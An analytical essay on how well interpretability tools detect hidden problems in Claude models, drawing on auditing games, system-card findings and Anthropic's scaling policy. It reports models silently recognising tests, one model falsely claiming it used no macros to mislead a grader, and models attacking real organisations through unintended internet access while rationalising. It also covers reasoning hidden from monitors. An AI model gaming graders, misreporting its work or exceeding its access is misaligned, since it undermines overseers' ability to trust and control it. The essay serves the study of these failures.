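Recent projects have built more models, but mainly by varying how researchers plant a flaw. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models and used them to produce 96 more, each with one of three quirks. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audits 163 models with planted biases in a clinical setting. These collections help researchers learn how training affects detection, but they can't show that a tool works on 29 different kinds of problem.

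### From planted problems to natural ones

Even a perfect score on hundreds of planted problems would be a fact about planted problems. Applying it to a new Claude model requires three premises:

1. Planted flaws resemble real ones in the ways that make a flaw easy or hard to find.
2. The auditors in the test know as little about the flaw as they would know about a flaw in a new model.
3. The model does not hide its flaw from the tools, in the test or in reality.

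The most studied question is how closely planted flaws resemble real ones, and the results are discouraging. Szablewski and colleagues gave small models harmless quirks, such as steering talk about food towards Italian dishes. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that every version of a quirk appeared about equally often in the model's answers. An auditor who looked only at behaviour would have seen little difference between the versions.

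White-box tools gave very different results on these models. An activation oracle revealed the quirk in 41.1% of tests on average. The figure was 10.8% for the most realistic training method, which mixed the quirk into one of the model's original rounds of training instead of adding it at the end. It was 16.3% for fresh models trained to imitate the flawed models' answers. No training method made the quirk easiest to detect across all the quirks and tools.

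A likely reason is that most researchers plant a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of unusual texts. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that the resulting changes in behaviour are concentrated in one main direction of the change in the model's weights. A natural flaw develops along with everything else the model learns, so it may not leave such a clear trace. In *How to train your model organism*, the Jacobian lens revealed less of a planted gender bias in models that had kept more of the original model's conversational quality. It revealed more of the racial bias in models that were more accurate on their clinical task.

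The tools also did best when they could compare the flawed model with a copy from before the flaw was planted. Anthropic could compare snapshots of Claude from training, but it wouldn't know which, if any, were free of the problem.

Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny their behaviour, which nobody does to a real model on purpose. A model that accidentally learned to exaggerate might admit it when asked. But measurements so far mostly suggest that the usual planted flaws are unrealistically easy for white-box tools to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a tool's gains on such flaws carry over to natural behaviour.

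Auditors in these games don't know what the flaw is, but they know that there is one, so they keep looking after an hour of finding nothing. In the sabotage test, the researcher even knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Designers can also unintentionally adapt their tools to the test. Anthropic used the same hidden-objective game to develop and score its 2025 agent, and acknowledged that this might make the score unrepresentative. Later Claude models may also be trained on descriptions of published games and recognise the answer.

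The hardest premise to test is that models don't hide their flaws from the tools. Researchers trained the models in these games to keep a secret in conversation, but not to disguise their activations. The games can therefore measure how often the tools find flaws hidden from users, but not flaws hidden from the tools themselves. The premise is reasonable for current models as long as developers don't train against internal readings. It is less reasonable for a model that knows about the tools and is capable enough to change how it represents its plans.

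### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

In May 2025, a few weeks after Amodei set the 2027 goal, Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued more generally that neither interpretability nor behavioural methods can detect deception reliably. He had once shared the view, common in AI safety, that looking inside a model is the way to do this, because a deceptive AI could fake its thoughts much less easily than its answers.

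Nanda gave several reasons. The tools are inaccurate and miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers about a model's internals to check their results against. Much of what a model does seems to come from a long tail of messy, half-learned rules, which might include deception. A capable model might also learn to make its internal computation unreadable. Above all, ruling out deception is very hard, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

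The auditing games support most of this. Sparse autoencoders missed the central concept in the hidden-objective game, and realistic training made quirks harder to read. Researchers who plant a flaw know what an audit should find, which weakens Nanda's point about measuring progress, but only to the extent that the three premises hold.

The argument does not refute the 2027 goal, because Nanda had a much higher standard in mind. Nanda suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of high reliability, and was mainly discussing AI far more intelligent than people. Showing that an audit detects more than 99.9% of problems would take 2,995 independent tests without a miss. Detecting most problems in the Claude models of 2027 is far easier. Nanda was also unsure how well the conclusion would hold after a breakthrough, or once large numbers of AI systems do the research.

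Nanda did not conclude that researchers should give up on interpretability. An imperfect tool is still useful alongside others if it catches problems that they miss. Suppose that a behavioural audit finds 60% of problems and a white-box audit finds 30%. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, so together they find 72%. The total stays at 60% if the white-box audit finds only problems that the behavioural audit also found, and rises to 90% if it finds only problems that the behavioural audit missed.

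A tool can lower an auditor's average success rate and still help it find a particular problem. In AuditBench, replacing the auditor's own questions with Petri, an automated behavioural tool, lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. But it raised detection of one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, from 17 of 64 attempts to 41. Petri would have been valuable as a separate check alongside the auditor's questions.

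There is still little evidence that white-box tools add such a layer. AuditBench's clearest white-box success was on the model that was sceptical of regulation, but behavioural tools found that problem slightly more often. The natural language autoencoder result is more encouraging because auditors without the tool could question the model freely and still almost never found its aim, but the test covered only one aim in one model. A more direct test would run the best behavioural audit on a large and varied set of flawed models, then give white-box auditors the flawed models that the audit missed, mixed with sound ones.

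## What interpretability has found in Claude models

Nobody has published such a test for a released model. The nearest substitutes are the white-box findings Anthropic has reported in system cards since September 2025. We can't calculate a detection rate from these findings because nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems. But we can ask whether each finding was already known from the model's outputs.

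### Claude Sonnet 4.5: suppressing the recognition of a test

Sonnet 4.5's system card, from September 2025, was the first in which Anthropic used mechanistic interpretability. The researchers were investigating a problem already visible in the model's outputs. They tested the model on 100 artificial scenarios that each tempted it to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

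The researchers first looked for internal signs of this recognition. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, then compared an early snapshot with the finished model to see which features had become more active. On the 100 scenarios, the largest increase was in a feature for fake or suspicious content. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also rose sharply on one or more tests of misbehaviour. For the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, before the model responded, so the features could not have been reflecting the model's own remarks about tests.

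They also exaggerated the differences between the new model and an older one. For each possible next word, they computed

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the new model gives "test" a score of 2 and the old model gives it 1, the amplified score with α = 1 is 3. The amplified model recognised tests more often and earlier, including in a case where Sonnet 4.5's output hadn't mentioned one. This suggested Sonnet 4.5 might sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

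To see whether the recognition affected behaviour, the researchers chose 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the assistant was in a simulated test conversation and one stating that it was talking to a user. They steered the model away from each direction in turn and reran the tests.

| Test | Remarked on a test, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Misbehaved, with a direction suppressed |
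|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less. Suppressing most directions raised the misbehaviour rate to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero, and suppressing the most effective raised it to 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly produced no misbehaviour.

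A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so one or two bad responses are weak evidence that steering along a direction had an effect. Eight or nine are unlikely to be due to chance, although the highest of 14 results tends to overstate the effect. Even with that steering, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

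In one scenario, a compliance scan was about to expose the model's own misconduct, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the testing directions, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This is evidence that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when it doesn't mention the test. But the steered model also skipped the deliberation it would normally write out before such a choice, so the steering may have worked partly by making it reason worse.

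Longer conversations with an automated auditor gave similar results. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained another system on private user data while acknowledging that the rules forbade it. In another conversation, it kept a mine at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning people downstream. In most cases, the steered model went along with harmful instructions and showed no sign of pursuing its own aims.

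The effect in ordinary, unsteered use seems small. Anthropic checked whether the features predicted which of 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot would be bad. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance. The earlier snapshot was also more sensitive to steering than the finished model, which suggests that training improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to spot tests.

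Behavioural methods found the evaluation awareness first. Interpretability then showed that it was one cause of the good scores, and roughly how much it contributed.

Haiku 4.5, a smaller model released the next month, had the same problem. Anthropic did not publish full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model so often said that it recognised them. The company expected that the model also recognised them when it didn't say so, because the scenarios were so alike, but it inferred this from the model's outputs. By the release of Opus 4.5 in November, Anthropic was listing evaluation awareness among the main subjects of its alignment assessment.

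### Claude Opus 4.6: three diagnoses before release

Anthropic audited Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, using sparse autoencoder features, circuit tracing and activation oracles, and described this work as experimental. The audit also used an early natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published what the autoencoder had contributed.

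Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before that mention, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the vodka with champagne. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and almost never any other.

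The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the best-supported diagnosis in the system cards, because the training data confirmed it without anyone having to interpret the model's activations.

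Automated behavioural audits had also found that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to use a calculator for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like a cover-up. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later drew on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the word where the model gave its answer, not earlier, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A circuit trace supported the finding that the model drew on its earlier answer. In the trace, a feature for "ends in 91", active since the original question, outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool. The trace provided less evidence about whether the model meant to deceive.

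The third diagnosis concerned the model's suspicion that it was being tested, which its outputs mostly did not show. In a well-known test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

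To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the explanation of any of those tokens referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of test questions. On seven of those ten sets, it never mentioned a test in its output.

Each response gets 50 explanations, so the tool has 50 chances to raise a false alarm. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of responses would count as aware of being tested. To estimate the false alarm rate, the researchers ran the same procedure on real programming sessions by Anthropic's staff. It flagged 2 of 50, both conversations about designing tests. They treated this 4% as roughly the level of noise, although 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Question sets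 that scored only a little over 5% are therefore weak evidence of awareness.

The researchers could not directly check how a model represents a conversation, so they tested whether the measure moved when it should. They rewrote the prompts in 11 sets to sound more like real use, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several changes were within the margin of error. They also steered the model towards and away from the representation of being in a test, and the measure rose and fell accordingly on all six sets they tried. The rewriting is the more independent check, because steering changes the same activations that the tool reads and could therefore move the readings even if the tool's interpretation of them were wrong.

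The finding mattered because the model's outputs alone suggested improvement. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's statement that the model mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 had. But other analysis, some of it from outside Anthropic, suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Because outsiders contributed, this discovery can't be credited to interpretability alone.

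METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. One premise was that the alignment assessment, including its interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. White-box auditors often miss planted goals, so the interpretability work adds only modest support for that premise.

### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5

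After releasing Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February, Anthropic began using white-box tools to search many transcripts for problems. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose card came out on April 7, it ran an automated search over transcripts from the model's training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of online notes on the card, the search flagged transcripts whose internal readings reached the 99th percentile. Such a threshold helps researchers choose what to read first, but it would flag some transcripts even from a perfectly honest model.

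In one transcript, the instructions forbade macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it had used none. Anyone who compared the code with the instructions could have caught this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the internal readings also showed the model reasoning about a grader and treating the line as a way to mislead it, though none of this reasoning appeared in the model's output.

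The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the model did things it was not allowed to do. Nearly all the severe cases involved earlier versions of the model, although Anthropic did not think the behaviour had disappeared completely. The newsletter writer akulakov reports that in about 29% of test sessions, the model represented that it was in a test without saying so. This figure can't be compared directly with the evaluation awareness figures for Opus 4.6, because it covers a different mix of tests.

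The researchers also looked at possible causes of the model's destructive actions. They found directions for emotions by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters who felt them. Steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering towards negative ones reduced them. One might expect the reverse, and reading transcripts would be unlikely to suggest this result.

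By the time Opus 4.7 came out, also that spring, Anthropic was presenting this white-box monitoring as an established part of its audits. The Opus 4.8 card followed on May 28. One of the main findings for both generations comes from a comparison in the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 reasoned about tests and grading at significant rates, and that neither model always put this reasoning into words.

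Digital Applied (2026), a technology agency that reviewed the June card, reports that in training exercises where cheating the grader was a particular risk, the model represented that it was facing a grader in about 24% of attempts, almost always silently. In 6% of attempts, it was actively trying to take advantage of this. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but did not change the code itself. A behavioural auditor could have noticed the hedging but would have had trouble explaining it.

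Behavioural tests had already shown that Mythos 5 also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a task. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This makes it less likely that the actions came from an innocent misunderstanding, which helps in choosing a remedy.

For Sonnet 5, white-box analysis was mostly consistent with the model's outputs. The model mentioned tests much more often than earlier models had, and Anthropic found that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

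In its July 24 card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties and restated its assessment that Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, posed very low alignment risk. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked real organisations.

### The cybersecurity-test incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems during a test built by an outside company. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models involved were Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5.

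Anthropic found these cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff gathering material for METR discovered a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. Anthropic found the same four cases and no others as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own tests, and reported on August 4 that the model had taken unauthorised actions.

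Anthropic searched text and logs, and no white-box tool detected any of its four cases. One reason to start with text is that white-box tools can take too much compute. Running a natural language autoencoder on every word of even one long transcript is impractical, let alone on 481 million transcripts.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it retracted this, acknowledging that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on with the task.

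Most of the evidence for this came from rerunning and questioning the models. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the pieces of evidence from its incident one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly done so about 1% of the time. At one decision point, adding more signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went on acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without the added signs. When the researchers asked whether its actions could do real harm, it wrote that this was possible in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note.

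The researchers used interpretability to test whether Mythos 5 doubted its own claim that its environment was simulated. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. In sentences where the model called its environment simulated, representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The natural language autoencoder gave a similar hint. Of 234 actions in which the model's text called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had explanations indicating that the environment was real. This count has no matched comparison, so it is hard to know how many of the 44 are mistakes by the tool.

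The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in Mythos 5's answers to their questions and found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430, or about 4%. Some of the tool's explanations described the model as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

The result for the internal research model was slightly more specific. The explanations showed rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real and while it was constructing reasons to continue. When the researchers asked what it would do if it knew a target was real, it said in 225 of 300 responses that it would not proceed, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway. Ten of the 210 contained the rationalisation signal. The researchers found no such signal in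 responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If those were only the other 15 responses, the comparison would mean little, because even at the same rate, 15 responses would contain no signal about half the time.

Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Its behaviour depended on permission. When the researchers edited the transcript to include a notice that access was forbidden, the share of runs in which it touched the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%.

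Anthropic says the white-box evidence is inconclusive on its own and only "weakly" suggests a mismatch between what the models wrote and what they represented internally. Its researchers put the most trust in the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, because they had more experience interpreting them. The interpretability results add some support because they agree with the behavioural experiments and don't depend on the model's honesty, but Anthropic would have reached much the same diagnosis without them.

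Comparing training methods gave the most useful clue to the cause. Anthropic had tried some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake, although it has not found a single root cause.

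The audits before release had missed the problem because none of them included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. When Anthropic later simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs. Behavioural testing could easily have revealed the tendency if someone had thought of the scenario. White-box tools could have revealed it too, but they would also have needed a transcript of such an exercise to analyse.

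### Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and silent reasoning

In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents. The card's white-box findings include three cases described earlier: the model that treated a conversation with a dependent user as a test without saying so, the choice that a model seems to have made before writing its reasoning about it, and the made-up test results for a browser game. Only the last was detectable from the transcript alone.

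Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, as Lindsey reported in the December update on the team's priorities. This is the most important result for interpretability from that model, and researchers can measure it without looking inside the model.

Suppose that a harmful plan takes five steps of reasoning, and that a monitor has an independent 50% chance of recognising each step it can read. The monitor has about a 97% chance of catching the plan if the model writes down all five steps, but only a 50% chance if it writes down just the last one. The other four steps still take place in the model's activations, where a white-box tool might be able to read them, much as researchers found "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin".

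Even abundant written reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's text led it to classify the situation as unreal. With the written reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This purely behavioural fix worked in this case because the harmful actions were visible in the logs. White-box monitoring would be most valuable where the actions look innocent and the reasoning is missing. The need for it has grown with Mythos 5.2.

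### The findings sorted

In the table, "found first" means that internal readings revealed something the outputs had not shown. "Explained" means that the behaviour was already known and interpretability helped to account for it. "Confirmed" means that the readings mainly supported what researchers had already concluded from outputs. Some findings could reasonably go in a neighbouring group.

| What interpretability did | Model | Finding |
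|---|---|---|
| Found first | Opus 4.6 | Silent recognition of tests, including on seven sets of questions where it never mentioned one |
| Found first | Mythos Preview | Silent recognition of tests, and silent reasoning about misleading a grader |
| Found first | Mythos 5 | Silent awareness of grading during training |
| Found first | Mythos 5.1 | Treating a conversation with a dependent user as a test |
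| Found first | September 2026 card | A choice about a harmful action that seems to have come before the written reasoning |
| Explained | Sonnet 4.5 | Good behaviour that depended partly on recognising tests |
| Explained | Opus 4.6 | Answers in the wrong language |
| Explained | Opus 4.6 | Ignoring a tool's result |
| Explained | Mythos Preview | Destructive actions, which steering along emotion directions made more or less common |
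| Explained | Mythos 5.1 | Invented test results |
| Confirmed | Mythos 5 | Recklessness that the model represented as a transgression |
| Confirmed | Sonnet 5 | Telling tests from real use |
| Confirmed, weakly | Mythos 5 and the internal research model | Biased reasoning in the incidents |
| Missed before release | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and others | The severity of the recklessness and biased reasoning behind the incidents |

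Interpretability found the problem first in 5 of the 14 rows, or about 36%. It played a part in 13, all of which count under a lenient reading of "detect most model problems" that includes problems someone had already found. That reading is too generous, because researchers often used the tools on a transcript that had already caught their attention. For Mythos 5.1, they ran the white-box analysis only on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged.

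Of the five rows where interpretability came first, four are about whether a model recognises a test or a grader, and the fifth is about when a model made a choice. These findings are important for deciding how far to trust an audit, but a white-box tool did not uncover a serious kind of harmful action that behavioural methods had missed in any of them. The two rows on the incidents cover most of the known damage to outsiders, and interpretability came first in neither, so weighting the count by harm would make it much less favourable to interpretability.

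The table also can't show what share of all problems the tools detect, because it includes only problems that somebody found and Anthropic chose to publish. The scan of 481 million transcripts doesn't provide the total number of problems either, because it looked for signs of internet access and would have missed a model that quietly misled its users.

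## What Anthropic's rules say about interpretability and release

A system card finding affects a release only if somebody has to consider it before deciding. Anthropic's main rules for release decisions are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The current version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. In mid-November, Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) found nothing newer than the August Risk Report on the company's policy page. The RSP mentions interpretability in one place and never names the interpretability team.

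### Who approves a release

Most of the approval process concerns the Risk Report. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues review it for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and the reviewers' comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and any development or release plans that follow from it. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

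Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so it releases many models between reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the risk assessments, which is the closest the policy comes to an approval step for a single model. Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis of any new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public.

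The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets unclear passages, reviews major contracts, receives reports of possible breaches, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The same person can therefore decide what the policy requires and whether a release satisfies it.

| Who | Part in the decision | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Internal experts | Assess the risks and draft the Risk Report | Not specified |
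| Other staff | Comment on the draft; can report breaches of the policy | A lightly redacted report for all staff with regular clearance; the full report for at least 200 people |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the report and the plans that depend on it | The report, internal comments and any outside comments |
| Board of directors | Usually none before approval | The decision, the report and the internal comments |
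| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Usually none before approval; can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers | The same as the board, plus regular briefings |
| Outside reviewers | Comment, normally in public | The report with almost no redactions |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. The co-founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The Trust could therefore replace directors who kept approving reckless releases, but it has no general right to stop a particular release.

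If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report in advance, along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

An interpretability researcher who thinks a model's internal readings show it is hiding something can say so in the internal comments. The two executives receive these comments before the decision, and the board and the Trust receive them afterward. The executives don't have to accept the objection or answer it in writing.

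The researcher could also file a report of noncompliance, anonymously if they prefer. Anthropic promises to investigate these reports, protect the people who make them, and give the board quarterly updates. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. But this procedure is for breaches of the policy. Executives who read the researcher's evidence, judged it weak and approved the release would have followed the policy, even if they were wrong about the model.

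Finally, the researcher could go public. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, but the researcher would still have to protect confidential information.

Outside reviewers can disagree publicly, but they can't block a release either. The RSP requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. In such a review, Anthropic can restrict only the publication of confidential information. Reviews so far have not always had these terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto its publication. METR had agreed to this before the company announced better access for evaluators. Anthropic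 removed nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

### The one reference to interpretability

Much of the RSP is a table of four dangerous levels of AI capability. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns AI that automates research. For each level, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry.

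Interpretability appears only in the company's own plan for automated research. Anthropic plans to run systematic alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and adversarial exercises to test its auditing methods. The plan doesn't specify which tools to use, what they should detect, or what happens if they find a problem.

The row on misaligned AI does not mention interpretability, even though interpretability is meant to find hidden aims. Anthropic plans only to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. The row's recommendations for the industry include evidence that models are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. A company could try to provide this evidence with behavioural tests alone.

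Anthropic recommends a much higher standard of evidence for automated research. It warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the results, so it wants developers to consider carefully whether key evidence is suspect. This is a strong argument for checking a model's internals, because a model can fake its answers more easily than its activations. Anthropic nevertheless did not recommend using interpretability. A rule written around today's tools might soon be out of date, but leaving the method open means that a company could follow every recommendation without employing any interpretability researchers.

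The level for automated research is no longer hypothetical. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If a normal year's improvements equaled a 9-fold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would equal an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

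Zinner reports that Anthropic disclosed on November 10, in an amended filing for its share sale, that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged in the Mythos 5.2 system card that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

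Anthropic has therefore reached the point for which it planned assessments that include interpretability. But the requirement for outside review applies to a model that itself crosses the threshold, so on a literal reading, a decision based on future models does not yet trigger it. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

### A commitment, a goal or a description

How much the plan binds Anthropic depends on what sort of statement it is:

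- **A commitment** is something Anthropic promises to do, such as publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff can report a failure to do it as a breach of the policy.
- **A public goal** is a dated target in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic can miss it or change it, but promises to report what happened.
- **A description of practice** is an account of what Anthropic does now. If a Risk Report describes a measure that reduces risk, Anthropic must keep to the description or report any noteworthy change.

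The reference to interpretability is worded as a commitment ("We will"), but it appears in the column of company plans. According to a footnote, that column only summarises commitments from other sections and related documents, and adds no plans of its own. No other section of the policy mentions interpretability. The plan appears to summarise a goal in the Roadmap, which Anthropic has since retired.

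Anthropic described its use of interpretability in its Risk Reports, so if it stopped, it might have to disclose the change. This is uncertain because the duty to report changes covers only measures that reduce risk, and the policy lists alignment tests separately, as evidence about a model.

### What the policy required before 2026

Earlier versions of the RSP set firmer conditions for release. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy matched capability levels with required protections.

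One of those requirements concerned misalignment. According to Anthropic's policy page (2026), if a model had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Interpretability could have been important evidence in such a case, though Anthropic did not name a method in its summary of the requirement.

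Anthropic practised for this with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned actions by the models it had deployed by the summer of 2025 would contribute to a catastrophe. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It still published a sabotage report for the model.

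Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger that would have stopped training unless the company could be certain of safety. One executive argued that following such a rule made no sense while competitors went ahead. Anthropic says that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped.

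Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that the new policy's design principle is flexibility. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider replies that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. Both points can be true, since a promise that its maker can revise is weaker than it sounds but can still influence decisions while it stands.

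Since the change, Anthropic has had to analyse misalignment in every Risk Report, not only when a model crosses a threshold. But under the old policy, a weak case about misalignment could in principle have stopped a release automatically. Now the executives weigh the case along with the benefits of releasing the model.

In two situations, the new policy still requires Anthropic to delay until its own safety case is strong enough. The first is when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will do so soon. The second is when all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

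Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can also pause when no rule requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

### The Roadmap goal of February 2026

Anthropic's most specific public promise about interpretability was part of a Roadmap goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", which the company set on February 19, 2026, with a target date of October 1. Anthropic's archive *Previous goals* (2026) contains the full text.

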